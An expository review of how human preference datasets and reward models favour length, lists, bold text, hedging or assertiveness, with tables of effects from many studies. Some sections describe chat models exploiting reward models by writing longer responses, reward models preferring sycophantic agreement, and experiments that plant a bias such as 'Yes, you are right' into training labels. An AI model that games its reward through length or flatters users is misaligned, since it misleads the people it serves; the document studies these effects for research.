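Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 pairs are discordant and the response with the list wins 200 of them. The difference is zero again, but the win rate is 50% with a margin of error of about 5 points, which rules out a strong preference. With only 20 discordant pairs, the margin would be about 22 points, which would rule out little. When every response has a list, there are no discordant pairs, so the win rate is undefined and the data rule out nothing.

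Real datasets come close to both situations. Of the 24 features with usable descriptions in HH-RLHF, none concerns lists, headings or bold text, so the dataset is poor evidence about formatting. It may still contain some variation in formatting, since a code with more entries finds more features. In Community Alignment, 12% of pairs differ in whether the response makes its answer depend on the user's circumstances, so annotators did have a choice, but the average effect on their preferences is only +1 point.

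### Formatting and assertiveness

The table lists the main style effects. The win rate is 50% plus half the effect. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the feature varies.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect in points | Win rate | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 59.5% | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of bullet points | −48 | 26% | 16% |
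| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 39.5% | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 43% | 23% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 46% | 22% |
| PRISM | No personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% | 20% |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 | 54% | 12% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 53.5% | 10% |

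Formatting helps on both Arena and Community Alignment, but the figures don't show that it matters more in Community Alignment. They measure different features, and Arena's figure, unlike style control, doesn't account for which model wrote each response. Prose responses in Community Alignment may also have less practical content. Offering cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details had an effect of −25 points in that dataset, and the regressions don't separate this feature from prose.

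Length is unlikely to explain the strong preference for lists in Community Alignment. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators preferred the response with more words in only 50.8% of 66,540 pairs from this dataset, compared with 55.7% to 62.3% in WebGPT, HH-RLHF, Stack Exchange and SHP.

The opposite signs for definitive wording on PRISM and Reddit are harder to interpret, because the method learned the two features separately and they describe different things. PRISM participants discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, where a definitive response takes a side. On Reddit, people mostly asked for advice, and a definitive response tells them what to do.

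PRISM participants also disliked responses that declined to give an opinion (−14) or expressed uncertainty instead of answering (−10). They strongly favored an informative answer of several sentences over a refusal or brief acknowledgment (+44), and they favored a neutral, formal tone (+9). They seem to have wanted a balanced, substantive discussion, which a single scale from hedged to assertive can't represent.

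The penalty for uncertainty or deflection in HH-RLHF is in the same direction as the hedging penalties that Sharma et al. and Zhou et al. found, but it also covers responses that never answer the question.

### The same feature in different datasets

For a stricter comparison, Movva and colleagues described twelve general features and applied those descriptions to every dataset. A language model judged which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They then estimated each feature's effect while controlling for length, leaving out any feature that appeared in less than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

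Some preferences still reversed between datasets. An informal, expressive tone made a response more likely to win on Arena but less likely to win on PRISM, where this was the largest effect. Giving a flippant joke instead of advice helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Reddit voters favored responses with a critical stance, while Community Alignment annotators disfavored them. These reversals generally separated Reddit and Arena from HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment.

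Visitors to Reddit and Arena vote as they please, while the other three datasets come from paid participants with instructions, who may reward a more serious tone. But the prompts also differ, since someone who visits Arena for fun will ask for different things than a PRISM participant who has agreed to discuss values. Because different people judged different pairs, the comparison can't separate the effect of the judges' tastes from that of the conversations.

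The reversals are also exceptions, since preferences broadly agree across datasets. Movva and colleagues found that direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting predicted winning fairly consistently across datasets. Eldagla and colleagues found that a reward function fitted to PRISM picked the preferred response in 59.8% of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 70.5% for one fitted to Community Alignment itself. Some of what the first function learned from PRISM therefore carried over, but it lacked much of the advantage of training on Community Alignment.

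Reversals can disappear when developers mix datasets. If informal responses win 54% of discordant pairs in one dataset and 46% in another, an equal mixture gives 50%, which looks like no preference about tone. A reward model trained on the mixture may still learn both preferences, because its input includes the prompt. It could learn to favor informality in a thread about cooking and penalize it in a discussion of abortion.

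### Inverse Constitutional AI

A second method asks a language model to propose preferences that might explain the labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a model one labelled preference pair at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles and keep one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, either voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. Principles that reproduce the labels well form a short list, or "constitution".

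To look for biases, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on 5,115 Arena pairs and 7,490 PRISM pairs. The percentages below are win rates among the pairs where the principle applied, with the share of all pairs where it applied in brackets.

| Response that … | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Is overly lengthy | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
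| Has a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| Takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) |
| Puts neutrality before information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |
| Feels more casual and friendly | 43.3% (61.2%) | 41.1% (74.5%) |

The preference for neutrality clearly reverses between Arena and PRISM. The comparison uses about 520 Arena pairs and 3,460 PRISM pairs, so the margins of error are roughly 4 and 2 points. Raters favored definitive stances on Arena, but the PRISM result is within the margin of error of an even split.

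PRISM's figure for length is almost the same as Arena's, even though PRISM's researchers instructed the models to keep their responses short. This fits the earlier suggestion that a preference for length can appear when the responses come from many different models.

Movva and colleagues found that informality helped on Arena, but in these win rates the casual response lost on both Arena and PRISM. The results may conflict because the win rates don't control for length. If casual responses tend to be shorter, they could lose for that reason and still win against formal responses of the same length. The two methods also word their descriptions differently, and a response can be friendly without jokes or emoji. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues used a third set of descriptions and found that PRISM participants preferred more polite and less casual language than Arena visitors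 did. The difference between the two groups is therefore better supported than the claim that Arena visitors like informality.

Movva and colleagues also ran Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets and compared the ten strongest features from each method on each dataset. With length controlled, 43 of their own 50 features predicted the label significantly, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for Markdown on Arena and tended to produce broader principles, such as answering the question directly with specifics. When they put both sets into one regression, 34 of their own features and 21 of the others remained significant, so each method found something that the other had missed.

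### How far to trust a model's reading of style

Both methods depend on language models to decide which response fits a description, and different models don't always apply a description the same way. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave identical principles to different models. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair of responses, they picked the same response 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated judgments by the same model.

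Tone appears to be harder to label consistently than formatting. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues had two people label 101 Arena pairs. Among the pairs that both considered relevant, they agreed on which response had more structured formatting 92% of the time, but on which was more confident only 67% of the time. Two AI judges also disagreed about confidence when they compared GPT-5.1-Chat's responses with GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated GPT-5.1-Chat as less confident (a strength of −0.12), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it as more confident (+0.44). They agreed much more closely on bold and italic text (−0.50 and −0.64).

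These tests compared the styles of two chat models, so they don't show that any particular reversal is an error. Using one judge for all datasets also reduces the risk of error. But a judge may still interpret "confident" or "informal" differently in a political discussion than in a request for a recipe, so a second judge is more important for checking reversals in tone than reversals in formatting.

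### Disagreement within a dataset

An average can also hide people who want the opposite. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, and many annotators judged enough conversations to analyze individually. Movva and colleagues let the coefficient of each feature vary from person to person:

P(A chosen by annotator a) = σ(α + βₐz + γℓ), with βₐ drawn from a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ

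As before, z is the difference in the feature and ℓ is the difference in length. A large τ means annotators disagree about the feature.

For prose instead of lists, β is −0.37 and τ is 0.42. Zero is therefore about 0.9 standard deviations above the average annotator. Annotators above zero prefer prose, and Movva and colleagues estimate that they make up 18% of the total. No other feature has a τ above 0.22. The strength of the preference also varied with age, gender and education.

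Knowing how much an annotator likes lists improves predictions only a little. Estimating this from up to 16 of the person's conversations raised the model's AUC by at most 1.1 points. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random win above a random loss, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from modeling users' individual preferences. They represented each user's reward as a shared part plus a personal part and fitted both to data from 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 pairs each. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They found no reliable gain on PRISM either, though it has far fewer pairs per person. When they added strong artificial differences between users to the PRISM data, their method recovered them, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

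These results are compatible with an 18% minority who prefer prose. Prose and lists differ in 16% of pairs, so even if the minority saw such pairs as often as everyone else, their taste would matter in only about 3% of all pairs (0.16 × 0.18). If they chose prose 60% of the time in those pairs, predicting prose for them instead of lists would raise overall accuracy by about 0.6 points, and only if the model had identified every member of the minority. Failing to improve predictions is therefore weak evidence that people agree about style.

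Judges can also favor the same trait to different degrees. Findeis and colleagues compared expert and non-expert annotators on MultiPref. The strength of the preference for verbose responses was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. For structured formatting, it was 0.22 to 0.23 among experts and 0.25 to 0.26 among non-experts. Both groups judged the same pairs, so different prompts or responses can't explain these gaps, though they could explain the reversals between datasets.

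### What the features leave unexplained

Movva and colleagues compared how well their features and a reward model trained on each dataset predict the labels. On average, the features reached an AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766.

| Dataset | Features | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 |
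| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 |

The features predict labels almost as well as the reward model on Arena, but on HH-RLHF they achieve only 30% of its improvement over guessing. The features therefore miss most of what makes HH-RLHF labels predictable, which could include qualities that depend on the prompt, such as whether the response answers it correctly. A high score for the features also doesn't mean that style explains the choices, because the features include topics, refusals and practical content.

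Data selection also limits the results. Movva and colleagues removed non-English conversations and questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, where accuracy might outweigh style. On Reddit they kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other, so the Reddit results apply only to pairs with a clear winner.

The feature descriptions are also approximate. Across the seven datasets, the correlation between a feature's values and a model's judgments based on its description averaged 0.33. For example, in Arena, Markdown formatting, which includes lists, has an effect of +19, but a feature described as "no lists or multiple options/steps" also has a positive effect, of +6. Perhaps visitors liked formatted text but disliked being offered several options when they had asked for one answer.

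All of these effects are associations, and some would mislead if read as statements of what people value. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability had an effect of −34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or left. In one example, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying secondhand for the sake of the environment. Annotators may have rejected such responses for raising something the user hadn't asked about. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize sustainability even when the user wants to hear about it.

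## How strongly reward models favor length and style

Most reward models in the table below score longer responses higher, and several strongly favor lists or bold text. The table includes only models whose preferences can be compared with a statistic for the labels they were trained on.

| Reward model | Year | Training data | In the labels | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | WebGPT comparisons | Longer response wins 55.7% | Correlation of reward with length 0.72 |
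| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | Stack Exchange | Longer response wins 59.6% | The same correlation 0.55 |
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | RLCD | Longer response wins 63.1% | The same correlation 0.67 |
| FsfairX, based on Llama 3 8B | 2024 | RLHFlow collection | Bold text in 2.40% of chosen and 1.74% of rejected responses | Prefers the version with bold text in 95.5% of edited pairs |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B | 2025 | HH-RLHF | Longer response wins 58% | Prefer the longer response in about 65% and 69% |
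| Four Gemma and Llama models | 2025 | Skywork collection | Response with a list wins 65.5% of discordant pairs | Prefer the more structured version in 89.5% of edited pairs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | Skywork collection | Chosen responses 84 tokens shorter on average | Correlation of reward with length 0.53 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 2026 | HH-RLHF | Chosen responses 2.87 words longer on average | Accuracy rises from 72% to 75% with length as an extra input |

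The last two columns rarely use the same scale, so the gap between them doesn't show how much training increased the bias. All of these reward models build on language models from 2024 or earlier, and newer reward models may behave differently.

### Length among responses to one prompt

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three datasets, starting each time from LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta. They then had a chat model write eight responses to each test prompt, calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight, and averaged the correlations. Comparing responses to the same prompt keeps differences between prompts from distorting the result.

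They also trained models on data balanced by length. They grouped the pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and dropped pairs until each difference was equally common in both directions. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 400, they dropped 100 of the 500.

| Training data | Pair accuracy | Correlation | Pair accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, balanced data |
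|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in reward among the eight responses (0.72² = 0.52).

The longer response wins less often in WebGPT than in the other two datasets, but the reward model trained on WebGPT has the highest correlation between length and score. This is probably because the model learned little besides length. Always picking the longer response would predict 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, and the reward model did only about 6 points better. The reward models for Stack Exchange and RLCD beat that rule by about 10 and 17 points, respectively. A high correlation can therefore mean either that length has a large effect on the score or that few other features affect it.

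The balanced WebGPT model no longer favored length, but it was barely better than guessing, so its low correlation may only show that it had learned almost nothing. With balanced data, the Stack Exchange model still predicted 61.9% of the labels, and its scores had almost no correlation with length, so a reward model can learn useful features that don't depend on length.

On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between length and reward score. Balancing removes the link between length and the label in the training pairs, but the correlation is measured on new responses. A model that learned to reward detailed suggestions would still score longer responses higher if they tend to contain more of them.

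Singhal and colleagues also added 25% more pairs to the training data. In each new pair, the preferred response answered the prompt and the rejected one answered an unrelated prompt. The correlation between reward and length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack Exchange and 0.43 on RLCD, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

The preference for length had a large effect once reinforcement learning trained the chat model to maximize reward. With the WebGPT reward model, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained when comparing responses of similar length, so nearly all of it came from writing more. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where responses had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

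### Confident mistakes

To find out how reward models came to favor length, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs. After each round of training except the first, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, then averaged these differences for each pair. An average far from zero means the model ranked the pair confidently, and the sign shows whether that ranking matched the label.

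Most leads were close to zero, meaning the model scored the two responses almost equally. When Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by lead, the longer-wins rate rose steadily with the lead. The chosen response was usually the longer one when the model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong, so its confident errors usually favored the longer response.

A reward model that scored responses mainly by length would produce this pattern. Its largest score gaps would be between responses that differed most in length, and it would be right only when the annotator had preferred the longer one. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the highest correlation.

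Singhal and colleagues suspected that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, had too much influence on training. They tested this by training new models only on pairs where the first model had not been confident, about half of the data. The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. It fell further on Stack Exchange, to 0.31, but accuracy there dropped from 70% to 59.5%. The easy pairs can't be the whole explanation, since most of the correlation remained on WebGPT and RLCD.

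### Models trained on HH-RLHF

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found that the scores of a reward model trained on HH-RLHF rose with length across 4,000 responses from a chat model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested reward models on labeled pairs from the same dataset, which makes their figures easier to compare with the labels. They reported accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response was longer (58% of the total) and pairs in which the rejected response was longer.

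These accuracies show how often each model preferred the longer response. The Qwen model preferred it in 80.7% of pairs in the first group, where the longer response was the right choice, and in 43.1% of pairs in the second, where it was the wrong one. Weighted by group size, this is about 65% of all pairs.

| Model | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, rejected response longer | Longer response preferred |
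|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 56.9% | About 65% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% | 47.6% | About 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected for length | 73.6% | 65.7% | About 57% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected for length | 69.1% | 66.4% | About 54% |

Annotators preferred the longer response in 58% of these pairs, and both uncorrected models scored it higher more often than that. When annotators preferred the shorter response, the Gemma model scored it higher slightly less than half of the time.

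To make the corrected versions, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trained the reward model so that its scores would not follow that prediction. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma. The small network's predicted reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off or fell slightly. This resembles the earlier evidence that extra length matters most to people when responses are short.

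*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. On Arena pairs in which visitors had preferred a clearly shorter response, the model agreed with them only 24.9% of the time. The test left out pairs in which visitors preferred the longer response, so it can't show how often the model prefers longer responses overall. The model also did no better than guessing on RewardBench, a benchmark of labeled pairs, where it scored 48.6%.

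Kim and colleagues also selected pairs from the RLHFlow collection in which the preferred response was longer, and rewrote the responses to be longer or shorter with the same meaning. In 47.4% of these pairs, the rewriting usually reversed a reward model's preference. This figure applies only to the selected pairs, not to the collection as a whole.

Training a reward model on a different part of HH-RLHF can even reverse the correlation between length and reward. The correlation was about −0.3 for Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness model, which predicted 68% of the labels correctly. Reinforcement learning with this model did not make responses longer.

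Oprea and Bâra gave a DeBERTa reward model response length as a separate input alongside the text. Pair accuracy rose from 72% to 75%, and AUC from 0.74 to 0.77. The gain shows that length helped predict the labels, but it does not measure how strongly the model favored long responses. It could mean that the text-only model had made too little use of length.

This gain warrants some caution because an indicator of whether the response was a refusal also raised accuracy by two points, even though refusals were about equally common among chosen and rejected responses. Oprea and Bâra suggest that such features help in combination with others. Repeated training runs would show how much of a two- or three-point gain is chance.

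### Length in the Skywork collection

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, found that a reward model favored length even though the chosen responses in its training data were shorter. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on the second version of the Skywork collection, where chosen responses averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, including the prompt. The model's scores on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, correlated with length at 0.53.

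Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned to favor length without any such preference in the data. But the longer response may still have won most pairs, because a few very long rejected responses could produce the 84-token difference, as in the invented example with the 650-word response. The correlation also combines responses to different prompts, so it may partly reflect which prompts were easy for the model. It was still 0.47 for a model they trained specifically to ignore which response was longer.

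### Edited responses and fresh votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four other reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, that were trained on this version of the Skywork collection. They used the counterfactual pairs described earlier, in which one version of a response has more of a feature than the other. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, language that agrees with or validates the user).

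The researchers collected new human votes on 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the features. Three of the researchers judged vagueness, because the questions were about language technology and required expertise. Their knowledge of the study could have influenced their votes.

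| Feature | Models prefer the version with more | People prefer the version with more | Models and people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% of pairs |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | – |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | More than 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | More than 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |

The models' preference rates were close to people's for structure but far from them for jargon and vagueness. The last column shows how often models and people disagreed on individual pairs, which similar averages can hide. They preferred sycophantic versions about equally often, but disagreed in 40.6% of pairs. If each had picked the sycophantic version at random half the time, they would have disagreed in 50%. For jargon, random choices at the rates in the table would produce disagreement in about 49%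 of pairs, so the models' choices did not help predict people's.

With 100 pairs per feature, the margin of error is about 10 points. The gaps of more than 26 points for length and jargon are too large to be due to chance, but small differences would not be meaningful.

Many of the labels on Bharadwaj and colleagues' 2,500 training pairs came from machines, although the paper describes them as human. The figures for these pairs therefore compare the models with their training data rather than with people.

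For structure, lists had a win rate of 65.5% in the training labels, well below the models' 89.5%. But people also preferred lists more strongly in the edited pairs than in the training data, probably because the two versions in each pair differed in little else. In the training data, a response with a list could lose because its content was worse.

Jargon had a win rate of 54.4% in the training labels, and the models preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of edited pairs. Both figures are near an even split, so the models did not clearly depart from their training labels on jargon, even though their preferences were far from people's.

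The models seem to have departed from both the training labels and the new votes on length and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people voted against both features, and that the correlations in the training labels were close to those in the votes. For length, this agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that chosen responses in the collection are shorter on average. The models still preferred the longer and the vaguer versions in about 60% of pairs.

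Averaged across the five features, the correlation with preference was −0.12 for the new human votes and +0.36 for the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. The ratio compares only the sizes of the correlations, which have opposite signs. The averages also combine features that people liked with features they disliked. With +1 and −1 coding, people's win rates correspond to correlations of −0.33 for length and −0.58 for jargon, while the correlation for structure would be close to +0.8. Because the −0.12 comes from the new votes, it doesn't measure the bias in the training labels.

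### Bold text, lists and emoji

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on the pairs described earlier, in which they had removed a single feature from one of two identical responses. If the feature did not affect a model's scores, each version would win half of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

The reward model FsfairX was trained on the RLHFlow collection. The table compares its preferences with the shares of chosen and rejected responses in that collection that contain each feature. The fourth column estimates the win rate on discordant pairs, as in the earlier Arena table.

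| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Implied win rate in the labels | FsfairX prefers the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 58% | 95.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening | 5.58% | 5.19% | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 49% | 28.5% |

The four features rank in the same order in the labels and in the model. FsfairX also scored the version with a list higher in 68.5% of pairs, and the version with emoji higher in only 15%. Zhang and colleagues say the direction of all these preferences is consistent with the training data.

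The model's percentages are further from 50% than the implied win rates, but they don't measure how large each effect is, because even a tiny bonus decides a comparison between otherwise identical responses. For example, a model that added 0.01 to the score of every response with bold text would prefer the bold version in 100% of edited pairs, but the bonus would almost never change which response it prefers in an ordinary pair.

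A reward model doesn't always prefer the features that are more common in the chosen responses it was trained on. Zephyr, a chat model, learned directly from the GPT-4 labels in UltraFeedback, and Zhang and colleagues derived its rewards from how much training had raised the probability of each response. Exclamation marks were less common in UltraFeedback's chosen responses than in its rejected ones (22.50% compared with 23.96%), but Zephyr preferred the version with exclamation marks in 72% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues call this result consistent with the training data, although their figures show the opposite. Zephyr's preferences did match the training data for links and affirmative openings.

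### Adding a known bias to the labels

Some researchers have added biased pairs to the training data, so that they know exactly what the labels reward.

Zhang and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback pairs that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the response with bold text or a list always beat an edited copy without it, and trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on the resulting data.

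| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of the data | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row represents no more than about 500 pairs. Adding 0.70% of pairs in which the response with bold text always wins makes bold text 0.7 percentage points more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. The gap in the RLHFlow collection is almost the same, at 0.66 points. A difference this small can therefore be enough to teach a model a consistent preference.

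The experiment makes the bias unusually easy to learn, because the added pairs differ only in the biased feature and resemble the test pairs. In RLHFlow, responses with bold text also lose many pairs. Before any biased pairs were added, the reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of test pairs, even though its training data contained no bold text. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that some of the preference came from the language model the reward model was built on.

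Li and colleagues tested an effect in both directions. They added the words "Yes, you are right" to responses in HelpSteer3 and varied how often the phrase appeared in the chosen response instead of the rejected one. Then they measured accuracy on clean test pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. These are the results for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model when 80% of the training data contained the phrase:

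| How often the phrase was in the chosen response | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy with the phrase in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

Adding the phrase to rejected responses lowered the model's accuracy when the phrase had usually marked the chosen response in training, and raised it when the phrase had usually marked the rejected one. When the phrase had marked the chosen response 50% of the time, adding it made little difference. The changes in accuracy are modest because the responses also differ in quality, so a bonus or penalty for the phrase changes which response scores higher only when the scores are close.

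Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same principle to reduce existing biases. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the label. After further training on 1,500 such pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness, the models' preference fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. Average scores on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

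The same treatment was less useful for structure, where the models' preferences were already close to people's. Their preference for structured responses fell by 10 points, and they disagreed with people on 17.3% of pairs, up from 12.6%, although that increase could be due to chance.

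## Whether reward models exceed the bias in their labels

A common argument holds that training turns a slight length bias in preference labels into a large one. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, conclude that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data. With the WebGPT figures from Singhal and colleagues, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- **P1:** The labels favor length slightly, since the longer response wins 55.7% of pairs.
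- **P2:** The reward model follows length closely, since its scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length.
- **P3:** Both figures measure how much length matters.
- **Conclusion:** Training enlarged the bias.

The third premise is the weak one. The longer-wins rate counts single human choices, and a different annotator could have made many of them differently. A reward model's scores don't have this randomness. Converting the 55.7% to a correlation of 0.11 doesn't make it comparable to the 0.72, because the 0.11 still describes noisy votes while the 0.72 describes noise-free scores.

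### A perfect model of a weak preference

Suppose that annotators pick the longer response in 56% of pairs, and that nothing except length helps predict their choices. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score the longer response higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference gives the longer response a 56% chance of being preferred, the same rate as in the labels.

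The reward model also ranks the longer response first in every pair, so counting how often it does so would make a 56% preference look like a 100% preference. If the score rose linearly with length, its correlation with length would be 1, however small the length bonus.

In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this result. They define bias amplification as predicting a label more often than it occurs, and show that even the best possible classifier can do this when its other information is weak. In a dataset on drug consumption, 78% of cases had the more common label, and a simple classifier predicted that label for about 90%. They call this kind of amplification unavoidable because removing it makes the predictions less accurate.

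A small lead can still have a large effect on the chat model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that the size of reward differences matters in reinforcement learning, not just the ranking. Under the standard objective, the best chat model multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model writes long and short responses equally often, a lead of 0.24 has the following effect:

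| Penalty β | Long responses after full optimization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.12 | 88% |
| 0.04 | 99.8% |

With the WebGPT reward model, Singhal and colleagues got responses averaging 230 tokens with a penalty of 0.04 and 120 tokens with a penalty of 0.12. A chat model can therefore become wordy even if the reward model matches the labels perfectly, so its wordiness doesn't show that the reward model enlarged the bias.

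### How much label noise could explain

Real reward models learn more than length, so they don't always pick the longer response. The following calculation is original but uses inputs from Singhal and colleagues. It estimates how often a model would pick the longer response if label noise were the only reason for the gap.

Let w be the longer-wins rate, a the pair accuracy, and P the share of pairs in which the model scores the longer response higher. Assume that the model is right equally often when it picks the longer response and when it picks the shorter one. In other words, length is related to the label only through the model's choice. The longer response then wins either because the model picked it and was right, or because the model picked the shorter one and was wrong:

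w = P × a + (1 − P) × (1 − a)

which rearranges to

2P − 1 = (2w − 1) / (2a − 1)

P would equal w if the model predicted every label correctly, and would be 100% if the model were only as accurate as always picking the longer response, as in the thought experiment. For WebGPT, the right-hand side is 0.114/0.23, or 0.50, so P is about 75%.

We can compare this with the measured correlation if we assume that reward and length follow a joint normal distribution. With a correlation of r, the longer of two responses then has the higher reward in a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs.

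| Training data | Longer-wins rate | Pair accuracy | Longer picks expected from noise | Longer picks implied by the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 75% | 76% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 74% | 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 72% | 73% |

The last two columns differ by one point for WebGPT and RLCD. For Stack Exchange, the model seems to favor length less than the calculation predicts. The calculation accounts for nearly all of the apparent gap between labels and models without assuming that training exaggerated the value of length.

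### Weaknesses of the calculation

The WebGPT estimate is imprecise because Singhal and colleagues measured pair accuracy on only about 1,600 pairs. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the expected share of longer picks could be from about 70% to 81%.

A bigger problem is the assumption that longer and shorter picks are equally accurate. Other combinations fit the same WebGPT labels and the same overall accuracy:

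| Accuracy of longer picks | Accuracy of shorter picks | Share of longer picks |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 59% | 67% |
| 61.5% | 61.5% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% | About 85% |

Singhal and colleagues found that the model's confident errors overwhelmingly favored the longer response. Under the assumption, the model should pick the longer response no more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A higher rate among errors would put the model closer to the last row, where it relies on length too much. But many of its confident correct picks were also longer, so the finding doesn't show how far the assumption is wrong.

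The first row uses the bell-curve model from Leino and colleagues' proof to describe the best possible predictor with WebGPT's longer-wins rate and pair accuracy. This predictor is slightly more accurate when it picks the longer response, because length counts as extra evidence for that pick. For Stack Exchange and RLCD, the best predictor would also pick the longer response in about 67% of pairs. The correlations imply that the three reward models do so in 76%, 69% and 73% of pairs, so all three may give length somewhat more weight than the labels justify, most of all the WebGPT model.

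The correlations also come from newly generated responses rather than the labeled pairs, as does the one that Shen and colleagues found for HH-RLHF. If longer responses happen to be better in the new set, a reward model that ignored length would still give them higher scores. Lamparth and colleagues formalize this point by defining a reward model's reliance on a feature as a joint property of the model and the set of responses.

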